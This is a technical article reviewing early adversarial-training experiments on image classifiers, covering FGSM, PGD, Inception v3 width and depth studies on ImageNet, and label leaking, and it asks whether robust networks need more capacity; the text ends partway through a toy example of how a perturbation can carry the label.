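# Model capacity requirements in early large-scale adversarial training of image classifiers

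## Adversarial training and the meaning of network capacity

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning classifier resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for slightly altered images that the network misclassifies, and the network learns from those images with their correct labels. Researchers first tried the method on small networks and handwritten digits, then, starting in 2016, on large networks and photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that larger versions of one photograph classifier resisted attack better. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that robust networks need significantly more capacity than ordinary ones. The strength of this evidence depends on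 the attacks used and on what "capacity" means.

The experiments use three labelled image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 reserved for testing. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually measure accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000.

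A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. Successive layers of arithmetic use adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, to turn the list into a probability for each class. A loss function turns these probabilities into a single number, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

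### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a classifier err. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the most that any pixel may change. Researchers state it on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST. A common CIFAR-10 budget of 8 is therefore about 0.03 on the MNIST scale, a tenth of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. A person can still read an MNIST digit after such large changes because nearly all its pixels are either black or white. At 0.5 the task becomes meaningless, since an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

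A linear classifier shows why small changes do so much damage. Suppose that it separates 3s from 7s by computing the score w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant, and that it answers "7" when the score is positive. An attacker who wants to lower the score should darken or lighten each pixel by the full ε, choosing the direction from the sign of that pixel's weight. Every pixel then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

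$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

Suppose all 784 weights of an MNIST classifier have magnitude 0.1 and ε is 0.1. An image of a 7 has a score of 5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 99.3%. Changing one pixel by ε shifts the score by only 0.01. Changing all 784 pixels in the worst direction for each lowers it by 7.84, to −2.84, and the probability of "7" drops to 5.5%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the score by about 0.28. The worst-case shift also grows with the number of inputs. With the same average weight magnitude, a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs would allow a shift of 30.72.

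This is the explanation that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave for adversarial examples in general. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. The same recipe should therefore work on them if the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

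$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss. FGSM is a single-step attack: it computes one gradient and takes one step of size ε. On a linear two-class model it finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model on MNIST's 3s and 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

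On a deep network the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point within this range. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, so a pixel with an original value of 100 could move up to 14 units but had to end between 92 and 108. On MNIST they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

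Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Because an attack can miss harmful perturbations, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can produce a bound far above it.

### Training against an attack

Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget, an objective that Mądry and colleagues wrote as

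$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over images and labels, δ is the perturbation, and the condition under "max" limits each entry of δ to at most ε in size. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the images using the network's current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, and updates the weights.

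Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives some mathematical support for treating attacked images as ordinary training data. It implies that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks of this kind are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

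The inner problem makes training slow. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more pair. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), training with a k-step attack therefore takes k + 1 times as much computation per batch as standard training, which means 8 times for the CIFAR-10 recipe and 41 times for the MNIST one. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the weight update and describes a k-fold slowdown. The total can be higher, because the harder problem may need more passes through the data. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that training until convergence may take close to 100 times as long as standard training. Seven-step training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one Titan X graphics processor, according to *Adversarial Training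 for Free!* (2019). That paper's method reduces training time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still trains its robust networks this way.

During training, the attack multiplies the computation a network needs, so large robust networks took the most computation to try. Once trained, a robust network classifies an image as quickly as an ordinary one of the same design.

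### Capacity, width and depth

A network's capacity is how complex a function it can represent. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) calls this expressive capacity and distinguishes it from effective complexity, the complexity of the function that a particular trained network computes. In the paper's example, the formula ax² + bx + c can express any quadratic, but with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 it is the straight line x + 1. Experimenters choose the expressive capacity when they design a network. Effective complexity also depends on the data and the training procedure, and may be far lower.

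Adding layers to a network cannot reduce its expressive capacity, because the extra layers could copy their input and leave the network's output unchanged. So if a deeper network fits its training images worse than a shallower one, suitable weights exist but training failed to find them.

Expressive capacity cannot be measured directly, so the experiments use the number of parameters, the width and the depth as proxies. Width is the number of units in each layer or, in a convolutional network, the number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. Depth is the number of layers. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters has 9 × (filters in the previous layer) × (filters in this layer) weights, which is 2,304 with 16 filters in both layers and 9,216 with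 32 in both. The increase across the whole network is not exactly fourfold because the first layer always receives the same three colour channels.

*Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the family of networks that later became common in CIFAR-10 robustness experiments. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers and ten times the original number of filters. The figures below, from the paper's experiments with standard training, show both growth rates.

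| Depth | Width factor | Parameters | Clean error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.6 million | 6.85% |
| 40 | 2 | 2.2 million | 5.33% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.9 million | 4.97% |
| 40 | 8 | 35.7 million | 4.66% |
| 16 | 10 | 17.1 million | 4.56% |
| 22 | 10 | 26.8 million | 4.44% |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5 million | 4.17% |

Larger networks also perform better under standard training, so showing that adversarial training has a special need for capacity requires showing that it gains more from size. Parameter count alone does not determine a network's accuracy. WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10 have almost the same number of parameters, but their error rates differ by half a percentage point.

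Computation grows with depth and width in the same way as the number of parameters. *EfficientNet* (2019) notes that doubling depth doubles the arithmetic while doubling width quadruples it. Training a network of twice the width with seven-step adversarial training therefore takes about 4 × 8 = 32 times as much computation per batch as standard training of the original network. "More capacity" can mean more depth or more width, and the better choice for a fixed amount of computation may depend on the goal. Zagoruyko and Komodakis argued for width over extreme depth in ordinary classification, partly because graphics processors handle wide layers efficiently. For adversarially trained networks, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found deep, narrow designs more robust than wide, shallow ones at equal computation.

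### The maxout experiment of 2014

The 2014 paper that introduced FGSM gave the first hint that adversarial training requires larger networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs, because a linear function that is constant in any region is constant everywhere. A network with one hidden layer can do both if it has enough units, since the universal approximation theorem guarantees that such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, though not that training will find the right weights. They concluded from this that adversarial training is clearly useful only when the model has the capacity to learn resistance to adversarial examples.

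A linear classifier can be robust even if its score changes when an image is perturbed. It withstands every permitted perturbation if its score favours the right class by more than ε‖w‖₁, where w is its weight vector and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Shrinking the weights does not help, because the score shrinks in proportion. The classifier can only shift weight towards more informative pixels, and if no good redistribution exists, adversarial training makes a poor fit worse. Whether a linear model is too weak thus depends on the data and on ε. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the final hidden layer of deeper networks, which has only a linear classifier above it, the networks underfitted, as predicted.

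Low-capacity models did not all fail in the same way. A shallow radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. A maxout network with standard training misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Maxout Networks* (2013) introduced networks whose units each output the largest of several linear functions of their inputs. They were designed for use with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. For adversarial training on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them with ε = 0.25. This lowered the clean test error of a maxout network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%.

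*Explaining and Harnessing* describes two changes made to fix the network's remaining errors on adversarial versions of its own training images. The first enlarged each layer to 1,600 units, which multiplied the connections between neighbouring hidden layers by about 44. The second used the error on adversarial validation images, instead of clean ones, to decide when to stop training. The larger network overfitted slightly with standard training, reaching a clean error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training.

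The larger network thus did worse than the smaller one under standard training and better under adversarial training, the pattern that later experiments reported on a larger scale. The evidence is thin, because the improvement from 0.84% to 0.782% amounts to about six of the 10,000 test images. Chance variation could produce a larger difference, and the new stopping rule may account for some of the improvement.

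Adversarial training improved robustness far more than clean accuracy. It reduced the FGSM error from 89.4% with standard training to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain came from the direction of the adversarial perturbations. The 17.9% figure still understated the network's weakness, because the adversarially trained network had a higher error, 19.6%, on FGSM examples computed on the original network than on those computed from its own gradients.

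None of these figures isolates the effect of network size on robustness. Isolating it would require the FGSM error of a small and a large network under each kind of training. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the FGSM error of an adversarially trained network with 240 units per layer, and they described the network with the 89.4% error rate only as "this same kind of model", without stating its size.

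## Inception v3 on ImageNet, 2016

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to make the comparison missing from the maxout experiment. They varied network size in two ways, first by adding layers and later by changing the number of filters in every layer.

The experiments started from Inception v3, an image classifier introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). It takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each image contains 268,203 numbers, about 87 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The network is 42 layers deep. Most of the layers are in ten "Inception blocks", each of which runs several convolutions with different filter shapes in parallel and joins their outputs. *EfficientNet* lists the network at 24 million parameters.

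### The training recipe

For training, Kurakin and colleagues chose a single-step attack that does not use the true label. The attack finds the class that the network considers least likely for the image, written y_LL, and takes one step of size ε that makes this class more probable:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

Unlike FGSM, which raises the loss on the true label, this least-likely-class attack lowers the loss on the class with the lowest predicted probability. Because it doesn't use the true label, it avoids label leaking, in which the perturbation encodes the label and the network learns to decode it. A distant target also suits ImageNet, which has many similar classes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed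 of dog to a very similar breed.

The choice of training attack made a large difference. Kurakin and colleagues tested each network with FGSM at ε = 16 after 90,000 training steps. A network with standard training classified 36.7% of the attacked images correctly. Training on least-likely-class examples raised this to 72.2%, and training with a randomly chosen target class raised it to 72.5%. Training with an FGSM variant that replaces the true label with the network's own prediction raised it to only 40.0%. Training on random noise within the same perturbation limit lowered it to 31.8% or 32.7%, depending on the kind of noise.

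One step of the final recipe ran as follows:

1. Each of 50 machines reads a batch of 32 training images.
2. The training program draws a separate ε for each of the first 16 images and attacks them using the network's current weights.
3. The 16 attacked images replace their originals. The batch now holds 16 attacked and 16 clean images, and no image appears in both forms.
4. Each machine computes the loss on its batch and the gradient of that loss. The program combines the 50 gradients and updates the weights once.

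The loss gives attacked images less weight than clean ones:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attacked}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\Big).$$

Here m is the batch size (32), k is the number of attacked images (16), and λ is their relative weight (0.3). The attacked images therefore account for about 23% of the total weight (4.8 ÷ 20.8), compared with half in the maxout experiment.

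The training recipe varies the perturbation budget ε because networks trained with a fixed ε were robust only at that value. Each ε is the absolute value of a normally distributed random number with standard deviation 8, and values above 16 are excluded. About half of the attacked images therefore had an ε of 5 or less, and fewer than one in ten had an ε above 12.

Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs according to their average and spread across the batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to mix clean and attacked images in every batch. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, later found that this mixing harmed robustness against strong attacks. Under the single-step attack, it looked like a reasonable compromise. Raising the number of attacked images in each batch of 32 from 4 to 16 improved accuracy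 at ε = 16 from 65.8% to 75.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 77.6%. Attacking all 32 added only 0.4 points at ε = 16 and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points.

Training lasted about 150,000 iterations, the first 10,000 of them on clean images only. With 1,600 images per iteration, that is about 187 passes through the training set, compared with 100 in the original Inception v3 recipe. The attack needed only one step and was applied to half of each batch, so it added about half of a forward and backward pass, and each iteration took roughly 1.5 times as much computation as in standard training.

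### Accuracy under single-step and repeated attacks

The main results cover Inception v3 and a deeper version with two extra Inception blocks. Kurakin and colleagues tested on the validation images with the single-step least-likely-class attack they used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct. Top-5 accuracy, given in brackets, is the share for which the correct class is among the network's five most probable.

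| Test images | Inception v3, standard training | Inception v3, adversarial training | Deeper network, standard training | Deeper network, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% (94.0%) | 77.6% (93.8%) | 78.7% (94.4%) | 78.1% (94.1%) |
| ε = 2 | 30.8% (60.0%) | 73.5% (91.7%) | 33.5% (63.3%) | 75.4% (92.6%) |
| ε = 4 | 27.2% (55.6%) | 74.0% (91.9%) | 30.0% (58.9%) | 75.7% (92.7%) |
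| ε = 8 | 27.2% (55.1%) | 74.5% (92.0%) | 30.0% (58.1%) | 75.6% (92.5%) |
| ε = 16 | 29.5% (57.2%) | 73.9% (91.4%) | 31.6% (59.5%) | 74.4% (91.6%) |

Adversarial training raised Inception v3's accuracy under attack from about 30% to about 74%, close to its accuracy on clean images. However, the adversarially trained network scored higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, which suggests that the attack was weak. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 8. The attack at ε = 8 must therefore have missed allowed perturbations that would have caused misclassifications.

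Multi-step attacks found many more adversarial examples than single-step attacks did. Kurakin and colleagues used two multi-step attacks, one that repeats the least-likely-class step and one that repeats FGSM. Both start from the original image and change each pixel by 1 per step, taking 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. The networks in this test had trained for 140,000 iterations, again with the single-step attack only. Top-5 accuracy is again in brackets.

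| Test images | Repeated least-likely-class attack, standard training | Repeated least-likely-class attack, adversarial training | Repeated FGSM, standard training | Repeated FGSM, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% (94.1%) | 77.4% (93.9%) | 78.3% (94.1%) | 77.4% (93.9%) |
| ε = 2 | 23.3% (49.3%) | 29.1% (56.9%) | 31.4% (43.1%) | 30.0% (44.3%) |
| ε = 4 | 5.5% (18.8%) | 7.5% (21.3%) | 28.1% (34.8%) | 25.2% (33.6%) |
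| ε = 8 | 1.8% (7.8%) | 3.0% (9.4%) | 26.4% (30.2%) | 23.5% (28.4%) |
| ε = 16 | 0.7% (4.4%) | 1.5% (5.5%) | 25.9% (28.8%) | 23.2% (26.8%) |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network's top-1 accuracy was about 74% under a single-step attack and 1.5% under a twenty-step attack. Against the latter, adversarial training improved on standard training by only 0.8 points at ε = 16 and by 5.8 points at ε = 2. Under repeated FGSM, it made top-1 accuracy slightly worse at every budget. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure at each budget gives the tightest bound. At ε = 16, the network's robust accuracy was therefore at most 1.5%.

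Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks. They saw this as mitigating, because an attacker without access to the target network must compute the attack on another one. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one standard Inception v3 also fooled a second copy with different starting weights, compared with 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack.

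### Two extra Inception blocks

Adversarial training had lowered Inception v3's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas on MNIST it had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps a network that overfits a small dataset, but ImageNet networks usually make many errors even on their training images, so a further constraint can reduce their accuracy. If so, a larger network should lose less accuracy, and they tested one by adding two blocks to the original ten.

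They concluded that the deeper network benefits more from adversarial training, in both robustness and clean accuracy. Whether it benefits more in robustness depends on how one measures the benefit. The following figures, calculated from the top-1 results above, give the gain from adversarial training and the remaining gap between clean and attacked accuracy, both in percentage points.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
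|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in attacked accuracy, Inception v3 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 44.4 |
| Gain in attacked accuracy, deeper network | 41.9 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Remaining gap, Inception v3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Remaining gap, deeper network | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

At every budget, adversarial training raised the deeper network's accuracy under attack by 0.8 to 1.7 points less than it raised the shallower network's. The extra blocks added 2.1 to 2.8 points to accuracy under attack with standard training, but only 0.5 to 1.9 points with adversarial training.

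Measuring gains in points puts the deeper network at a disadvantage, because it started higher and attacked accuracy has little room to rise above clean accuracy. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy after adversarial training allows for this, and it was smaller for the deeper network at ε = 2, 4 and 8 and equal at ε = 16. The deeper network also lost less clean accuracy, 0.6 points instead of 0.8. However, the table does not show that adversarial training improved the deeper network's attacked accuracy by more.

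Even the supported statement rests on small differences between single networks, and Kurakin and colleagues gave no error bars for this comparison. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy near 75%, the choice of images alone produces a 95% margin of about ±0.4 points for each figure. Training the same network again adds further variation. The appendices to their paper contain two more adversarially trained Inception v3 networks, apparently made with the same recipe, as reference points for other experiments. Their top-1 results allow a rough check:

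| Adversarially trained network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, main comparison | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Inception v3, from a test of activation functions | 77.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Inception v3, from a test of batch composition | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Deeper network | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

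At ε = 16 both additional networks scored higher than the deeper one, and at ε = 8 one of them did. Their remaining gaps at ε = 4, 8 and 16 were no larger than the deeper network's. The network from the batch-composition test lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy relative to its standard-trained counterpart, the same as the deeper network. The order reverses on clean top-5 accuracy, where the deeper network lost 0.3 points and Inception v3 lost 0.2. The deeper network beat all three smaller ones only in clean accuracy and in attacked accuracy at ε = 2 and 4, and its remaining gap was the smallest only at ε = 2. Modest changes to the recipe had effects of a similar size. Switching off dropout or label smoothing, two regularisers that Inception v3 uses by default, raised attacked accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points.

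*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) provides a larger contrast in model size. It applied the 2016 recipe to Inception-ResNet v2, which has 56 million parameters, and tested it alongside the original adversarially trained Inception v3. The tests used the single-step attack, a version that first takes a random step to expose gradient masking, and a two-step attack. The table gives top-1 error rates at a budget of 16, first for standard training and then for adversarial training.

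| Least-likely-class attack | Inception v3 | Reduction | Inception-ResNet v2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 69.6% → 26.6% | 43.0 points | 50.7% → 21.4% | 29.3 points |
| Single step after a random step | 80.0% → 64.8% | 15.2 points | 56.3% → 37.5% | 18.8 points |
| Two steps | 86.3% → 58.3% | 28.0 points | 69.9% → 41.6% | 28.3 points |

Inception-ResNet v2, the larger network, again gained less from adversarial training than Inception v3 under the plain single-step attack, but it gained slightly more in percentage points and clearly more in proportion under the two stronger attacks. Adversarial training removed a third of Inception-ResNet v2's errors under the random-start attack, compared with a fifth of Inception v3's. These figures fit the capacity claim better than the two-block comparison does, and they show that which network gains more can depend on the attack.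 But Inception-ResNet v2 also has residual connections, which Inception v3 lacks, so the two networks differ in more than size.

### Changing the width

Adding blocks changes several features of a network at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3 by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the arrangement of layers fixed. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the networks ranged from about 6 to 90 million parameters. At each width they trained one network in the standard way and one on adversarial examples from the single-step least-likely-class attack as well as clean images.

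Accuracy on clean images rose with ρ throughout, but by smaller and smaller amounts. To separate robustness from this general improvement, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean images. A ratio of 1 means the attack did not lower accuracy.

With standard training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the widest networks may overfit in some respect. However, Mądry and colleagues later found that on smaller images, extra capacity made networks with standard training more robust to single-step attacks.

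With adversarial training, the ratio under single-step attacks kept rising with width and came close to 1 at ρ = 2. Kurakin and colleagues could not train networks large enough to find where the improvement ends. Under repeated attacks, the ratio also tended to rise with width, but it stayed well below 1 for every network. Standard and adversarial training responded differently to size in the width experiment, so it is better evidence than the depth comparison that adversarial training has a special need for capacity.

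The ratio is an imperfect measure of robustness, however, because it can fall while accuracy under attack rises. For example, a network that scored 76% on clean images and 30% under attack would have a ratio of 0.395. A wider network that scored 79% and 30.5% would have a ratio of only 0.386, although it would classify more attacked images correctly. The ratio's peak at an intermediate width under standard training may therefore be partly due to clean accuracy rising after accuracy under attack had levelled off. The ratio can also be high for a useless classifier. One that gave the same answer to every image would have a perfect ratio of 1 but an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

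The ratio also does not show how much accuracy there was to gain. At the ordinary width, the results in the main comparison give ratios between 0.95 and 0.96 under the single-step attack, so a rise to 1 would add about four points of accuracy. Under the repeated least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, the ratio at the ordinary width was about 0.02, and doubling it would still leave the network wrong on about 97% of attacked images.

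A high ratio can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak, and extra capacity may contribute to both. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a sufficiently expressive network can lower its loss in single-step training either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient no longer points to the harmful changes. Some of the improvement with width under single-step attacks could come from this curving. This is less of a concern for the results under iterative attacks, but those results include exceptions to the trend.

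### Training on repeated attacks

Single-step training gave no protection against multi-step attacks, so Kurakin and colleagues tried training on multi-step attacks. They reported that the networks did not become robust and that clean accuracy dropped significantly, but they published no accuracy figures for these runs. Training with a 20-step attack on half of each batch takes about 11 times as much computation per iteration as standard training, compared with 1.5 times for a single-step attack. Computation still limited adversarial training on large datasets in 2025, when *Generalist++* cut the training attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments.

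"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested that "much larger models" might be necessary for robustness to inputs as varied as those produced by iterative attacks. This was a guess, since the widest networks in the paper had trained only on single-step attacks, and it reported no attempt to train a larger network on iterative ones. The trend in the width experiment made the guess reasonable, but training on iterative attacks could have failed for other reasons, such as an attack that always started from the original image or batches that were half clean.

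Design choices other than size also affected accuracy under repeated attacks. An appendix to "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports results for networks trained with the single-step attack as before, but with a different activation function, the simple non-linear function applied to each unit's output. Capping the output at 6 raised accuracy under the repeated least-likely-class attack at ε = 2 from 30.2% to 39.8%, with no loss of clean accuracy. A function that shrinks large outputs back towards zero raised it to 47.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. With either function, accuracy at ε = 16 was at most 2.4%. Some of the gain may arise because both functions have regions with little or no gradient, which would weaken the attack. Under repeated FGSM, the second function lowered accuracy.

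In 2018, Kannan and colleagues tested another possible cause, the lack of a random starting point, by training the same Inception v3 on repeated attacks that had one. Training took about six days on 53 graphics processors. Accuracy under the worst of several attacks, with budgets up to 16, rose only from 1.5% to 3.9%. The lack of a random start thus explains little of the 2016 failure, but this attempt still mixed clean and attacked images, so the mixing remains a possible cause.

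Later results count against the guess, at least for smaller budgets. Xie and Yuille nearly doubled the robust accuracy of a 152-layer network, from 20.9% to 39.2% at ε = 16, just by leaving clean images out of training. That network has 60 million parameters, two and a half times as many as Inception v3, so some increase in size may still have been necessary at this budget. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that even minor changes to architecture and training scheme significantly affected robustness. The closest comparison in size is ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with about 28 million parameters. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), it was trained with a two-step attack at ε = 4 and classified 46.2% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The 2016 network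 classified 7.5% correctly at the same budget under a weaker attack.

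## Label leaking and misleading robustness in single-step training

Single-step training can produce misleading robustness scores. Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and another on single-step least-likely-class examples, each for 150,000 iterations, then tested each network with the attack used in its training. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

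| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% (93.2%) | 86.2% (95.9%) | 87.6% (96.4%) | 88.7% (96.9%) | 87.0% (96.4%) |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% (93.7%) | 72.8% (91.1%) | 73.1% (91.1%) | 73.4% (91.0%) | 72.0% (90.3%) |

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Yet the network's error rate fell from 23.4% on clean images to 11.3% on FGSM images at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label with a simple, predictable rule, so a network can learn to recognise the perturbation and recover the label from it. They found a weaker form of the effect with other single-step attacks that use the true label. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are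 more varied.

### Leaked labels and the proposed remedies

Kurakin and colleagues defined label leaking for individual images. A label has leaked if and only if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. By this definition, labels can leak even when the attack lowers overall accuracy.

Label leaking had occurred on MNIST in 2014. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained digit classifier from *Explaining and Harnessing* and found that it leaked most at ε = 0.3, on 79 of the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leaks corrected. The error rate was higher on attacked images than on clean ones at all seven budgets Kurakin and colleagues list, from 0.05 to 0.5.

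Leaking can also mislead a researcher who is choosing a training attack. An appendix to the 2016 paper compares networks after 90,000 training steps, all tested with FGSM:

| Training attack | Uses the true label | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% |
| FGSM | Yes | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | No | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% |
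| Step that makes the prediction less certain | No | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Step towards a random class | No | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| Step towards the least likely class | No | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% |

FGSM training scores highest in every column for attacked images and lowest on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues discounted its scores on attacked images as artificially high and recommended training with the random-class or least-likely-class step instead.

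They advised against testing with any single-step attack that uses the true label. One substitute is to run FGSM on the label the network predicts, and another is to push the whole set of predicted probabilities away from those for the clean image. The first substitute removes the impossible scores, but it may not remove the underlying problem. On every image the network classifies correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the attack is identical to FGSM with the true label. A network that can decode FGSM perturbations would recover its own prediction, so its accuracy under attack would stay close to its clean accuracy and it would look almost perfectly robust.

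### How a perturbation can carry the label

A toy classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, shows the mechanism. The classifier answers with the sign of a score f(x), so y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the answer is right. One unit computes a score u(x) from the centre of the image, using weights whose absolute values add up to 10. Around the centre lie 100 border pixels that have the same grey value in every clean image. Let t be the average change in these border pixels, which is 0 for a clean image. Two more units respond only when t is large:

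$$f(x) = u(x) + t - 60\max(0,\,t-0.05) + 60\max(0,\,-t-0.05).$$

On a clean image, both extra units are off and the gradient of the score with respect to t is positive. With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore darkens the whole border if the true label is +1 and brightens it if the label is −1. The border's perturbation is always the same pattern multiplied by +ε or −ε, and the sign reveals the label.

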